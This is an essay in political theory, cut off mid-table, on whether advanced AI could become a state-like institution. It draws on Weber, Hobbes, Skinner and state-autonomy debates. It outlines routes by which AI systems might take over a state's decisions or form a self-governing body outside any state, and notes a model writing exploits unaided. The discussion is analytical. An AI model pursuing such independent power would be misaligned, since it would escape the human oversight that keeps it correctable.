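# Could advanced AI be a state-like institution? Artificiality, agency and autonomy in the theory of the state

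## What would it mean for an AI to be "state-like"?

A state is an organisation that makes binding rules for the population of a territory, backs those rules with force, and outlasts the people who hold its offices. Political theorists since Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, have described it as an artificial person, made by people but acting in its own name. France signs treaties, owes money and owns buildings, and its treaties and debts remain in force after the ministers who signed them die. Business corporations work in much the same way. A few writers have also compared AI systems to states and corporations. Runciman (2017), a Cambridge politics professor, drew the comparison in *States, corporations, thinking machines*, a talk to machine-learning researchers given years before today's "AI agents" went on sale.

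Could an advanced AI system, or many such systems working together, itself become an institution of this kind? The question is difficult partly because "agent", "autonomous", "artificial person" and "sovereign" each mean one thing in political theory and another in writing about AI. An argument that switches between the two meanings can seem to prove much more than it does.

### Weber's state

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state twice. The more famous definition comes from a lecture he gave in Munich in January 1919. In the abridged translation in Hurst's *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (2019), Weber calls the state a "human community" that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory.

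Weber (1947) gives the longer version in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of his treatise. There a state is a "compulsory political association with continuous organization" whose staff successfully uphold their claim to that monopoly. Both versions define the state by its means because Weber could find no purpose common to all states, which have at one time or another pursued nearly everything from feeding people to patronising the arts. He did not think that states run mostly on violence. A tax office sends letters, as a club collecting subscriptions might, but the state can eventually use force against somebody who ignores them.

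In Weber's longer definition, "compulsory" means that the rules bind everyone who meets some criterion, such as birth or residence, whether or not they agreed, unlike the rules of a chess club, which bind only those who join. "Political" means that a staff enforces the rules throughout a territory by using or threatening force. "Continuous organization" excludes groups such as a raiding party that takes tribute once and leaves. The monopoly allows other people to use force, but only as far as the state permits. Weber's example is a father disciplining his children, which he saw as a leftover from an older, independent authority that had sometimes extended to life and death. "Legitimate" describes what people believe and doesn't imply approval. In the lecture, he gave three grounds on which people accept rule: long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the validity of law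 and the competence of those who work by its rules.

In the lecture, Weber defined the state as a human community, which would rule out an AI state from the start. The treatise instead describes an association with a staff, a body of rules and people who obey. Weber plainly assumed that humans would fill every post, but force, territory and rules do not obviously depend on the staff being human. The best reason to think they do is his requirement that the staff orient their action to the rules, which seems to take some understanding of rules. Whether any AI system has that understanding is disputed.

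### The rest of the vocabulary

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises what people, or AI agents, do together. A public library, for example, can still exist after all its librarians and readers from 1930 have gone. Weber wrote that an organised group exists as long as there is a probability that somebody will act to carry out its rules, even if every individual in it has changed. States are institutions in this sense, though most institutions are not states.

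An artificial person, such as a limited company, is an entity that human arrangements create and that can act, owe and own in its own name through representatives. If a company's driver knocks down a garden wall, the company owes the money for the wall, and a lawyer may deal with the claim on its behalf. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that corporations already fit the textbook description of an intelligent agent. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, and complained that few people notice the artificial creatures they already live among.

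Philosophers of AI have recently given "artificial person" a second meaning. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system could have a sense of justice and a conception of the good to live by, the two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls thought sufficient for full membership of a political society. They conclude that it could in principle, even without feelings, though they do not believe that any current system does. An artificial person in their sense could be a fellow citizen with claims on everybody else, whereas in Hobbes's sense it is closer to the state that citizens belong to.

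In philosophy, an agent is anything that represents how the world is, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue them. A cat that hears a tin opening and runs to the kitchen is an agent in this sense. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) takes an account of this kind from the philosopher Christian List, on which a suitably organised firm, court or state really is an agent. On the rival view, groups have goals and beliefs only in an "as if" sense. List (2021) compares these "group agents" with AI.

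An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon might search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the field has no widely accepted definition, so anyone counting these products has to choose their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which surveys thirty products including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, uses four criteria. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, break a high-level objective into smaller ones, change things in the world beyond the conversation, and cope with loosely specified new tasks. In practice, a system met the second criterion if it could use outside software at least three times unaided, and the third if it had write access to a computer.

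Staufer and colleagues add that they use words such as "agentic" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without implying anything about human-like intention. So showing that a product passes their test leaves open whether it passes List's.

### Three routes

Somebody who predicts a state-like AI could have any of three quite different developments in mind.

(a) A state uses AI to depend less on its people. Rulers have depended on people so far because, as Weber's lecture explains, lasting rule takes a staff as well as equipment. Rulers keep the staff loyal with pay and social honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing these was the final basis of the bond between them. A human ruler who could replace clerks, police officers and soldiers with machines would still give the orders, but would need far fewer people to carry them out. The ruler would therefore have fewer people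 to keep loyal.

(b) AI runs a state's apparatus. The ministries and courts keep their names and legal powers, but AI systems make the decisions. No sharp line separates this from ordinary office automation, but Weber's contrast between officials and politicians helps to distinguish them. For Weber, a good official conscientiously carries out an order even when she thinks it wrong, while a political leader takes personal responsibility for what he does and cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else. If AI systems fill only the official's role, humans still control the state, however much of the work the systems do. If ministers come to sign whatever the systems propose, because they cannot check it or no longer know how to manage without the systems, then AI has taken over the leader's role too.

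(c) An AI body stands outside any state. One system, or a great many AI agents, acquires resources, runs by its own rules and has no government above it. This would be hard to achieve on Weber's definition, because where a state holds its monopoly on legitimate force, anyone else's right to use force comes from the state's permission. An AI body with that permission would be part of the state's order, and one that used force without it would be an outlaw, at least until it defeated the state. An AI body might also use no force on humans, and only trade, keep records and settle disputes among its own members. It would then be an institution, but not a state in Weber's sense.

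The routes can overlap. A government that automates its offices to get rid of troublesome clerks may start on (a) and end up on (b) without anyone deciding to.

Despite how they sound, "sovereign AI" and "artificial state" don't refer to any of these routes. Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean national control over the AI infrastructure and models their countries rely on, though Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that most of what companies sell under that label still depends on foreign technology. The historian Jill Lepore uses "artificial state" to mean the digital machinery with which governments and companies automate and control public discourse, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*. In her account, a handful of billionaires steer this machinery.

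### Four conditions

To be an independent, state-like institution, a future AI system would have to be made by people and last over time, be an agent, be autonomous, and hold an authority that others obey. It might meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

People clearly make AI systems, but it is harder to say whether one lasts, because something has to stay the same over time and software can be copied, split and restarted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats this as a problem for governments, which have no settled way to tell where one AI agent stops and the next begins. It proposes a legal form, the "A-corp", that ties agents to identifiable humans and gives officials an entity they can name. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a running copy of a language model may exist for only a few minutes, which they think counts against its being a person. Short-lived copies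 need not rule out a lasting institution, though, since institutions such as libraries outlast the people who work in them.

An AI system can also last for a more ordinary reason, which *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes. Once an organisation has redesigned its procedures around the system, and its staff have learned to work with it rather than around it, removing it becomes very disruptive, and the next version tends to grow out of the old one. But lasting alone does little to make an AI state-like. The same article gives markets as a contrast, since a market coordinates the behaviour of huge numbers of people, yet nobody can attribute a decision to it.

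*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) sets out a dispute about whether AI systems have agency. A sceptic can accept that talking about an AI system's beliefs and goals helps predict its behaviour, and still insist that there is only mechanism underneath. The reply, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that if observers cannot explain a system's behaviour without such talk, that is at least good evidence that the system really has beliefs and goals. This reply has some force here, since nobody can open up a state and find a belief inside it either. But attributing a goal to an AI system may be useful during one task and much less useful after that, whereas an institution would need goals that last for years.

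"Autonomous" is the most ambiguous of the four. Staufer and colleagues use it to mean automation without a human in the loop, and expressly not independent volition. At their minimum level, the system does most of a task by itself but still relies on a person for the critical decisions. This is operational autonomy, the extent to which a system works without human direction or approval.

For Weber, a group is autonomous if its own members set its rules on their own authority, and "autocephalous" if its chief and staff are chosen under those rules rather than by outsiders. He thought it best to treat a group with neither property, such as a regiment, as part of the larger body. A regiment may fight for weeks out of contact with headquarters, but its orders, officers and purpose still come from elsewhere. An AI agent that works all night on a task somebody else has set is in a similar position.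 Political scientists who call a state autonomous mean that it can form and pursue goals that do not merely reflect the demands of groups in its society. A system could have a great deal of operational autonomy without being autonomous in either of these senses.

Weber defines power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance. Authority is narrower, the probability that particular people will obey a particular command that they regard as legitimate. He mentions a Bedouin chief who levies payments on the caravans that pass his stronghold. The travellers pay, but they don't belong to any group he heads.

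Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who want to count some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society alongside people, states and enterprises, give more familiar examples. A bank freezes an account in response to a fraud-detection system, and millions of drivers change their route in response to a navigation app. Nobody has ordered the drivers to do anything. The freeze does bind the customer, but only through the bank's contract and the courts that enforce it. Without them, the software's output would be a suggestion. For an AI body to have authority of its own, people would have to accept its right to command, as they accept a judge's.

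### Why now

For a long time AI systems mostly produced text or scores for a person to act on, and the comparison with states could remain theoretical. Staufer and colleagues surveyed thirty AI products and found that 24 had been released, or had gained major new abilities to act, in 2024 or 2025. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. In testing, it found serious vulnerabilities in all the major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them, almost always with no human guidance after the opening request.

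Governments already use automated systems to approve or refuse benefits, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that some of these systems work too fast or at too large a scale for people to meaningfully review individual cases. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers future AI agents that are subject to the law, use it to advance their own interests, and make and enforce it.

Each of these developments bears on one or two of the four conditions. Could a single AI body meet all four, and if so, by which of the three routes?

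## In what sense is the state an artificial person?

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war in which king and Parliament had both claimed to speak for England. Parliament's defenders argued that power came originally from the people as a single body, which Parliament represented most faithfully. Hobbes replied that the people are not a single body until somebody represents them. According to Simendic's *Hobbes on Persona, Personation, and Representation* (2011), Hobbes took over his opponents' vocabulary of persons and representatives and used it to argue for undivided authority. The chapter that sets out this vocabulary has no counterpart in his earlier political works, as the historian Quentin Skinner points out in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007).

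### How to make a state

In the *Introduction* to *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes writes that life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part inside, so a watch can be said to have an artificial life. He describes the heart as a spring and the nerves as strings. Human skill can also make an "artificial man", the state, which is bigger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him. Sovereignty is its soul, the magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, the laws are its reason and will, and civil war is its death. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't explain how a large number of separate people could create a state.

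Hobbes begins his explanation in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He defines a person as somebody whose words and actions count either as his own or as representing those of another man or thing. The word comes from the Latin for an actor's mask. Somebody who speaks for himself is a natural person, and somebody who speaks for another is an artificial one. A solicitor is therefore an artificial person while she writes "my client accepts your offer". Here Hobbes calls the representative the artificial person, whereas most people now use the phrase for the thing represented, such as a company or a state. Much of the later disagreement about him comes from these two uses.

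Hobbes uses "actor" for a representative who has permission to act, and "author" for the person who owns the actor's words. Authority is the right to do something, and the actor gets it from the author. If a woman authorises an agent to sell her house, his signature binds her as fully as her own would. If he also sells her car, that sale doesn't bind her, and the buyer should have checked his authority. An actor who falsely claims to have authority binds only himself.

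An actor can also represent something that cannot be an author, such as a bridge. The bridge's overseer can collect money and hire masons in its name, on the authority of its owners or governors. Hobbes adds that nobody can represent a bridge until there is a civil government.

For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person when one man or one assembly represents it with the consent of each member. The unity comes from the representative, because nothing in the crowd itself makes its many members one. If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for it, because the minority's votes cancel out an equal number on the other side and the votes left over stand uncontradicted. An evenly split assembly is often "mute", and one in which any member can veto the rest is not a representative.

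Chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, uses these ideas to explain how people form a state. People need protection from invaders and from each other, and their promises are worth little unless somebody can enforce them. Bees and ants manage without a government because they agree by nature, but people agree only by covenant. So each person in effect tells every other that he will give up his right of governing himself to this man, or this assembly, if the other does the same. The future subjects make this covenant with one another, and the sovereign promises nothing in it. The covenant makes the crowd, united in one person, a commonwealth, or state, and "he that carrieth this person" is the sovereign.

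The sovereign, then, plays the part of the state. Skinner (2013) points out in *A Genealogy of the State* that the state therefore keeps the same rights and obligations even as sovereigns come and go and subjects die and their children replace them. Hobbes also allows that a conqueror can found a state, but Skinner notes that Hobbes fully worked out his theory of representation only for states that people set up by agreement.

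### The king's loan

Suppose a king borrows a million crowns from a foreign bank to build a harbour, with repayment due in fifty years. He dies, and his granddaughter succeeds him. Thirty years after the loan, the country peacefully abolishes the monarchy and elects an assembly to govern instead. When the loan falls due, the assembly repays the bank, even though its members never borrowed anything and some of them hated the king.

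On Hobbes's theory, the king borrowed the money for the harbour as an actor, in the state's name. If he had borrowed to buy a racehorse for himself, he would have acted as a natural person, and the debt would have been his own. His subjects had authorised him without limit, so the bank did not need to worry that harbours were outside his authority. His signature therefore bound the state, which still owed the money after he died. The assembly now represents the same state, so it has to pay that state's debts.

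Skinner's main argument for treating the state as a person is public debt, which the legal historian F. W. Maitland also thought an exemplary case. The people can't be the debtor, he says, because a large enough debt is more than they could pay, and the government that borrowed can't be either, because its fall does not cancel the debt. Only the state lasts long enough to owe the money and eventually repay it. Skinner thinks contract law leaves no other way to make sense of such debts.

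This is probably too strong. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century reformer who wanted to rid the law of fictions, could have answered that there is only a rule requiring whoever runs the treasury to pay the holders of old bonds out of taxes. The bank would still get its money. But the rule has to specify which treasury, which is difficult if the country splits in two or a neighbour annexes it. The obvious way is to ask whose debt it was, and the answer refers to the state again. Calling the state a debtor may be shorthand, but lawyers would find it very hard to do without it.

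The bank should worry more if the republic came out of a civil war. In Hobbes's Introduction, civil war is the artificial man's death, and people with no representative are only a crowd again. If ten years passed with no sovereign, on a strict reading the state that borrowed the money no longer exists, and the assembly represents a new one. Hobbes used the phrase "artificial eternity of life" for an orderly succession from one sovereign to the next. Skinner borrows the phrase for the state, and his state seems more durable than Hobbes's.

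### What kind of person is it?

Hobbes held that the state is the seat of sovereignty and that its command makes law, but he also wrote that it can do nothing by itself and is "but a word, without substance". Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, calls this one of the most enduring puzzles in theories of government. His solution is to class the state as a "purely artificial" person, like a bridge, which is a person only because somebody represents it. A client who sends a lawyer to court, by contrast, is also a natural person and could have spoken for himself.

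Runciman, in a reply to that article, preferred "person by fiction". Hobbes's definition allows people to attribute words to someone or something "truly or by fiction". They attribute a lawyer's words truly to the client who authorised him, but when an overseer signs for a bridge, they pretend that the bridge has agreed to something. Runciman thought that the state was a person by the same sort of pretence, which gave it an identity that outlasted each sovereign without making it a being that could turn against the sovereign. Skinner later adopted this wording, and QMUL's *Thomas Hobbes and the idea of the State* (2014), a notice for one of his lectures, uses it. The change matters less than it might seem, because on either description the state could not have authorised anybody.

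But Hobbes's own remark about bridges causes trouble for both versions. He says nobody can represent a bridge before there is a civil government, because somebody must first have the right to appoint an overseer. If the state were a person in the way that a bridge is, a state would have to exist before anyone could make one. *Leviathan Inc* also rejects the fiction reading. It traces how Hobbes's use of "person" changed from book to book and concludes that it misconstrues him to say fiction creates the commonwealth. A defender of Runciman could reply that the state is a special case, in which the subjects' covenant takes the place of the bridge's ownership. This is possible, but Hobbes doesn't say it.

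*Personality, authority, and self-esteem in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2021) offers a different solution, on which the state closely resembles a natural person. On this reading, even a single human being is a person through representation, because he represents himself whenever he speaks on his own behalf. The sovereign represents each subject directly, and the state consists of all these relationships. This puts some limit on the sovereign, because nobody can do in my name what I could not do in my own name. Hobbes thought that a reasonable person, neither too proud nor too humble, acts to preserve himself and seeks peace where he can. If a ruler starts punishing people at random, his subjects can no longer see his acts as theirs, and he stops representing them.

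*Who speaks for the corporation?* (2024) similarly argues that the shareholders of a business corporation become a single person by authorising an assembly to act for them, and that they are ultimately responsible for what it does in the company's name.

The 2021 reading fits Hobbes's text better than the fiction reading does, because Hobbes insists that every subject is an author of the sovereign's acts. But it has more difficulty explaining who owes the king's loan. Everyone the king represented may have died by the time the loan falls due, so their grandchildren must somehow have become authors of his signature, whereas on Runciman's reading the same fictional person still owes the money.

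Sean Fleming, a political theorist, thinks both sides have paid too little attention to Hobbes's double use of "person", which can mean either someone who represents or someone who is represented. An estate agent is a person in the first sense, and her client is a person in the second. *The two faces of personhood* (2021) argues that Hobbes's state is a person only in the second sense, as a character that the sovereign plays. The state has no will apart from the wills of its members and representatives. The only groups in Hobbes that might act for themselves are representative assemblies, which do debate and vote. Fleming's *Hobbes and the Personality of the State* concludes more generally that something can be a person without any built-in capacity for reason, intention or action.

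Rilla, in *On Sean Fleming*, objects that the role of the state comes with its own intentions. Hobbes writes that if a sovereign grants a subject a liberty that would undermine the sovereign's authority, everybody should understand that he did not will it. So what the state wills can differ from what the man on the throne wants, and Rilla concludes that the state is an agent, though only by fiction. But Shakespeare's text settles what Hamlet wants, and an actor can play him badly, even though there is no Hamlet who wants anything. Rilla agrees that the state has no mind in which its intentions occur. The remaining disagreement is over whether intentions without a mind are enough for agency, which depends on what it takes for any group to be an agent.

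The king's loan doesn't require the state to be an agent. A baby can inherit a house and owe tax on it without understanding houses or tax, if a guardian can sign for her. A state could owe a million crowns in much the same way.

### Groups that exist before the law

All these readings of Hobbes agree that there is no state until people arrange for somebody to represent them. The idea that a group is a person only by fiction is much older. Simendic traces it to Pope Innocent IV, who decided in the thirteenth century that an association could not sin or be excommunicated, because a human being is really a person and a group is not.

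The German legal historian Otto von Gierke rejected this view in the later nineteenth century. He argued that guilds, towns and village communities are real persons with lives and wills of their own, and that the law recognises them but doesn't create them. Maitland translated part of Gierke's work into English in 1900. He found support for Gierke's argument in English clubs and religious congregations, which had long held property through trustees and acted as units without a charter from the Crown.

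Hobbes and Gierke would disagree about a village whose people have grazed their sheep on the same common for three hundred years under unwritten customs. Hobbes would say the villagers become one person when somebody represents them. Gierke would say the group already exists before a lawyer draws up its charter. If the king later revokes the charter, someone who holds the fiction view would say the corporation has ended, whereas Gierke would say the king has wronged a group that still exists.

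Maitland's view is harder to classify. Skinner counts him among the writers who extended the theory of fictitious persons to the state and regarded the state as the most "triumphant" fiction of all.

Gierke's theory easily explains why a debt survives a civil war. The nation that borrowed the money still exists, and only the people who act for it have changed. But the theory is more convincing for villages than for states. Distant officials drew the borders of many states around people who had very little in common, and those states owe their debts just as France does. Crediting a group with a real will is also politically dangerous, since somebody may claim to know what that will is. Skinner describes how the English philosopher Bernard Bosanquet identified the state in 1899 with what each citizen would will if he were completely rational, which implies that a citizen who disagrees with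 the state is mistaken about his own will. Gierke's view of guilds and villages doesn't entail Bosanquet's view, but it is close to it.

### Machine or person?

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, published a book on Hobbes's Leviathan in 1938. He saw the Introduction's comparison of the state to clockwork as the key to the whole theory. Hobbes had treated the human body as a mechanism and then designed the state on the same plan, which in Schmitt's view made it the first great machine of the technical age. Hobbes meant the sovereign to be the soul of the state, but in Schmitt's reading a machine's soul is just another of its parts. Schmitt thought that making the state a machine had ruined it, because any group that gained control could use it for its own ends, as political parties, trade unions and churches eventually did.

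Hobbes's references to joints, strings and springs give Schmitt some support. But Hobbes also calls the human heart a spring, so if mechanical parts stopped the state from being a person, they would stop humans from being persons too. The definitions in chapter 16 also don't mention machinery, and instead concern whose words are attributed to whom.

Runciman has made a similar reply to Hannah Arendt, who feared that the modern state would turn people into unthinking functionaries. In a 2021 lecture, which a blog transcribed as *if the state is an artificial version of us* (2022), he argued that she was wrong to assume that the state, as a machine, must side with the other machines in an age of artificial intelligence. He said that Hobbes's state is "more than a machine, it's a kind of person", which people built to resemble themselves and perhaps to keep the machines under control. Runciman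 admitted that he didn't know whether it would control them. He also said that an artificial person can be stupid and cruel, just like a natural one.

Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation* takes the opening of *Leviathan* more literally than either of them. It reads Hobbes as describing the construction of an artificial intelligence whose will belongs neither to the members of the state nor to its sovereign. This attributes far more to the state than chapter 16 does, where human authors and their representatives do all the willing, and it is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's remark that the state is "but a word".

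### What follows from artificiality

An artificial thing can be real. Hobbes calls the union of subjects in their sovereign "a real unity of them all", and even on Runciman's reading the fiction concerns only whose words the sovereign speaks. The state's soldiers, prisons and tax demands are real, and they affect even people who think the state is only a figure of speech.

Artificial things also don't have to work mechanically. An orchestra is a human arrangement, with rules about who sits where and who follows whom, yet its players use their judgement in every bar. Hobbes's state depends on judgement too, since its subjects covenant to submit their own judgements to the sovereign's. Its artificiality does mean that it can't act unless somebody acts for it. Without a representative, a state can't sign a treaty or repay a loan. Hobbes assumed that the representative would be a man or an assembly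 of men.

People who make something may be unable to control it afterwards. Hobbes's subjects create the sovereign but cannot give him orders. They have authorised all his actions in advance, he uses their strength "as he shall think expedient", and he has made them no promise they could hold him to. Hobbes intended this, because he thought subjects who could overrule their sovereign would soon return to war.

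But Hobbes's own theory of authority also allows authors to limit what an actor may do for them, and his actions beyond that limit do not count as theirs. How much control people keep over an artificial person therefore depends on the terms on which they set it up, and on whether anybody can still enforce those terms. The founders of a state eventually die, and their grandchildren inherit its debts and a government that they never authorised.

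## What does it mean to call a state autonomous?

Imagine a country where four hundred families own most of the farmland. Parliament passes a law that caps each family's holding at fifty hectares. The state takes everything above the cap, pays for it in thirty-year bonds, and sells it cheaply to the tenants who already farm it. The landowners campaign against the law for years and lose.

Many political scientists would call this an autonomous act by the state. But they might mean any of six things, and the same reform can be autonomous in one sense and not in another. To be autonomous is to be free from somebody in some respect, so it helps to ask whom the state is free from and how anyone could find out. All six senses differ from what engineers mean when they call a machine autonomous, which is that it runs without supervision.

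### Other states, and the people in office

A sovereign state has supreme authority at home and is legally independent of other states. A law passed by its parliament is a sovereign act if no foreign government has the right to order or cancel it. Japan's land reform after the Second World War fails this test. The Japanese parliament passed the law and Japanese officials applied it, but the American occupation authorities had pressed for it and could have overruled both.

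A legally independent state may have little independence in practice. Iran was a sovereign state in 1951, when Muhammed Musaddeq's government nationalised the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. *The Limits of the State* (Mitchell, 1991) recounts how the United States helped enforce a British-led embargo on Iranian oil and then, when Musaddeq held firm, organised the coup that removed him and restored the shah's power, though Iran remained sovereign in law. But Mann (1984) observes in *The autonomous power of the state* that a superpower can install a friendly regime abroad but can't get it to follow instructions closely.

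Skinner's state is autonomous in a different way, as a person distinct from both its rulers and the people they rule. The land reform bonds are therefore the state's own debt, just as the king's harbour loan was. If the landowners win the next election and repeal the law, their government will still have to pay the bondholders. The test for this kind of autonomy is whether the state's debts and property survive a complete change of rulers and subjects.

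A state could pass that test even if landowners ran every ministry, because Skinner's sense requires only that they do so in the state's name. So the fact that the state is distinct from its citizens doesn't mean it must have aims that none of them share.

### The propertied class

Marxists have usually held that the state serves whichever class owns the land, factories and banks. But states sometimes do things that powerful members of that class hate.

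Marx encountered the problem of state autonomy in France, where Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, won the presidency in 1848 and overthrew the parliamentary republic three years later. Marx wrote in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) that the machinery of government had been the ruling class's instrument under the previous regimes, and that only under Louis Bonaparte did it "seem to have made itself fully independent". He qualified the claim with "seem", and he also thought that most of the propertied class had wanted this. They had turned on their own politicians and newspapers, and preferred to give up governing and keep their property under a strong ruler who would let them get on with business.

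Later Marxists called this relative autonomy, meaning that the dominant class does not directly control the state, but the state still serves the economic order that class depends on. Ralph Miliband and Nicos Poulantzas debated the idea in the *New Left Review* between 1969 and 1976. According to the encyclopedia article *Miliband–Poulantzas debate*, Miliband saw the state as a direct tool of the capitalist class, a view critics call instrumentalism, while Poulantzas saw it as a structure that keeps capitalism going in the long run and needs some freedom from every class to do so.

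Viewpoint Magazine's *Bernstein in Seattle* (2016) quotes a passage from Poulantzas's review of Miliband's book, in which Poulantzas argues that the propertied class consists of "diverse fractions", such as landowners, bankers and manufacturers, who want different things. A state that took orders from one fraction would sacrifice the others, so it can look after the whole class only by keeping some distance from each fraction. Poulantzas also complained that Miliband had no theoretical framework for his facts. In *The Capitalist State*, Miliband took this as a charge of "abstracted empiricism", which he found odd because he had made similar complaints about others.

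On Poulantzas's view, the land reform is almost a textbook case of a state that is free of the four hundred families but still tied to capitalism. The reform hurts the landowners, but former tenants who now own their fields buy more tools and cloth and have less reason to join an uprising. Cheaper food also lets factory owners pay lower wages.

If this theory is right, the state should be willing to break up estates but unwilling to abolish private property. But almost every land reform in a capitalist country stops short of abolishing private property, as does every refusal to reform, so both fit the theory. To test it, someone would have to say in advance what a state that wasn't serving capitalism would have done. In her 1985 essay *Bringing the State Back In*, Skocpol similarly complains that neo-Marxists rule out many kinds of autonomous action "by definitional fiat".

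Fred Block, an American sociologist who was then a Marxist, thought the idea had a worse problem. In his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin reprinted with a 2020 epilogue, he asked what keeps the state's autonomy relative. If the ruling class steps in when the state goes too far, its members must understand their long-term interests and be able to act on them together. But a class that capable wouldn't leave the state much freedom, and the theory becomes instrumentalism again.

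Block solves this by dropping the assumption that capitalists know what capitalism needs, as opposed to how to make money. The people who manage the state have to worry about keeping order, and whatever their politics, they depend on a reasonable level of economic activity. In a slump, tax revenue falls, loans are harder to get, and voters blame whoever is in office. But private investors mostly decide how much activity there is. Each considers wages and markets, and also whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether the government will interfere. Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence. When it falls, investment falls, and ministers are in trouble even though nobody has threatened them.

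Block then describes what tends to happen when a left-wing government wins an election and tries to make major reforms, drawing on several cases including Salvador Allende's Chile. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can reassure them by dropping its programme. If it goes ahead, firms raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, the trade balance worsens and money leaves the country. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. Business owners can no longer set their prices or move their money, so they stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods disappear from the shops, and the government loses its majority or falls to a coup. There may well be conspiracies, but he thinks they are "basically superfluous".

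In the land reform, Block would look at investors who own no land. A shoe manufacturer may worry that a parliament that caps farms will cap factories next. If enough manufacturers worry about this and invest less, ministers may raise the compensation or postpone the second stage. Block's account gives a better test than Poulantzas's because it predicts that the government will retreat when investment drops, even if the landowners have stopped lobbying.

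Block expects the investors' veto to fail in a major war, when government orders keep factories busy, and in a deep depression, when investors have little left to withdraw. Franklin Roosevelt could make his neighbour Henry Morgenthau Treasury Secretary and take the United States off the gold standard partly because nervous investors in 1933 had nowhere safer to send their money. Block also includes postwar reconstruction, and Japan's land reform fits that case. But his scenario combines the cases that went badly. Governments that pushed through large reforms in ordinary times would be evidence against his argument, and the essay doesn't survey them.

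### Society at large

Poulantzas and Block think capitalism always sets the outer limit of the state's freedom. Skocpol, quoted in Miliband's *State Power and Class Interests*, thought that Marxists had failed to treat the state as "a structure with a logic and interests of its own". She uses political scientists' usual definition of an autonomous state as one whose goals don't simply reflect the demands of groups in its society. She says there is little reason to speak of states as important actors if they lack such goals.

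She distinguishes this from capacity, a state's ability to achieve its goals. A ministry might devise the land reform by itself but have too few surveyors to carry it out.

Eric Nordlinger, an American political scientist, had already argued in *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981) that even democracies are autonomous much of the time. He distinguished three types of case. In the most dramatic, officials do something that the most powerful groups oppose, as in the land reform described above. In the second, officials change the groups' minds first. The ministry might spend two years persuading landowners that bonds are better than a peasant revolt, then pass the law with their grudging consent. In the third, the two sides agree from the start, perhaps because the landowners all want to move to the city and are glad to sell.

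Nordlinger counts even this last case as autonomous, because the officials are still acting on their own preferences and nobody has shown that the landowners made them do it, though nobody has ruled that out either. When officials and landowners want the same thing, we need to know what would have happened if the landowners had changed their minds, and we can't learn that from the fact that the two sides agree.

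It is also unclear who counts as "society". The landowners opposed the reform, but two million tenants may have supported it. If tenants' unions forced it on a reluctant cabinet, then the state was independent of the landowners but not of the unions. To call the state autonomous in Skocpol's sense, one would want to find that the ministry's files contained the plan before any union demanded it.

Her best cases come from Ellen Kay Trimberger's work on "revolution from above". In Japan's Meiji restoration, Atatürk's Turkey, Nasser's Egypt and Peru after its 1968 coup, military and civilian officials seized the state and used it to destroy a landed upper class. Trimberger proposes a practical test of autonomy. Officials are relatively autonomous if they don't come from the dominant landed, commercial or industrial classes and don't form close personal and economic ties with those classes once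 in high office. In a crisis, officials who meet both conditions may dispossess the dominant class, while those who keep their ties carry out milder reforms, as in Prussia between 1806 and 1814, Russia in the 1860s and Brazil after 1964.

This is the strongest evidence in the literature for this kind of autonomy, since it is hard to see which powerful group in Egypt or Peru ordered the destruction of the landowners. But the evidence covers only seven cases, and it would help to know about officials without such ties who left the landlords alone.

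Skocpol gives several reasons why officials develop aims of their own. They deal with foreign threats, copy foreign models and have to keep order, and career officials who train together come to think alike. The officers behind Peru's coup, for example, had attended military schools that taught economic planning along with counterinsurgency.

State autonomy can also take much less dramatic forms than a coup. Hugh Heclo, studying pensions and unemployment insurance in Britain and Sweden, found that civil servants had contributed more consistently to these policies than parties or interest groups. Much of their work was figuring out what had gone wrong with the previous policy. They had more influence in Sweden, where a centralised bureaucracy existed before full democracy.

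Skocpol expects autonomous officials' policies to strengthen the officials' own position, whatever else those policies do, and she doesn't assume that such officials are wise or selfless. She also notes that the same state can gain and lose autonomy over time.

### Mann's two kinds of power

When people complain that the state has become too powerful, they might mean that its rulers can do what they like, or that it reaches into everything. The sociologist Michael Mann separated these two kinds of power. Despotic power is the range of things a state elite can do without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Mann's example is the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed, at least if the person is nearby. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A modern state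 that collects income tax at source has a lot of it, while the Roman emperor had fairly little, even though he was regarded as a minor god.

Either kind of power can be high or low without the other, which gives Mann four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
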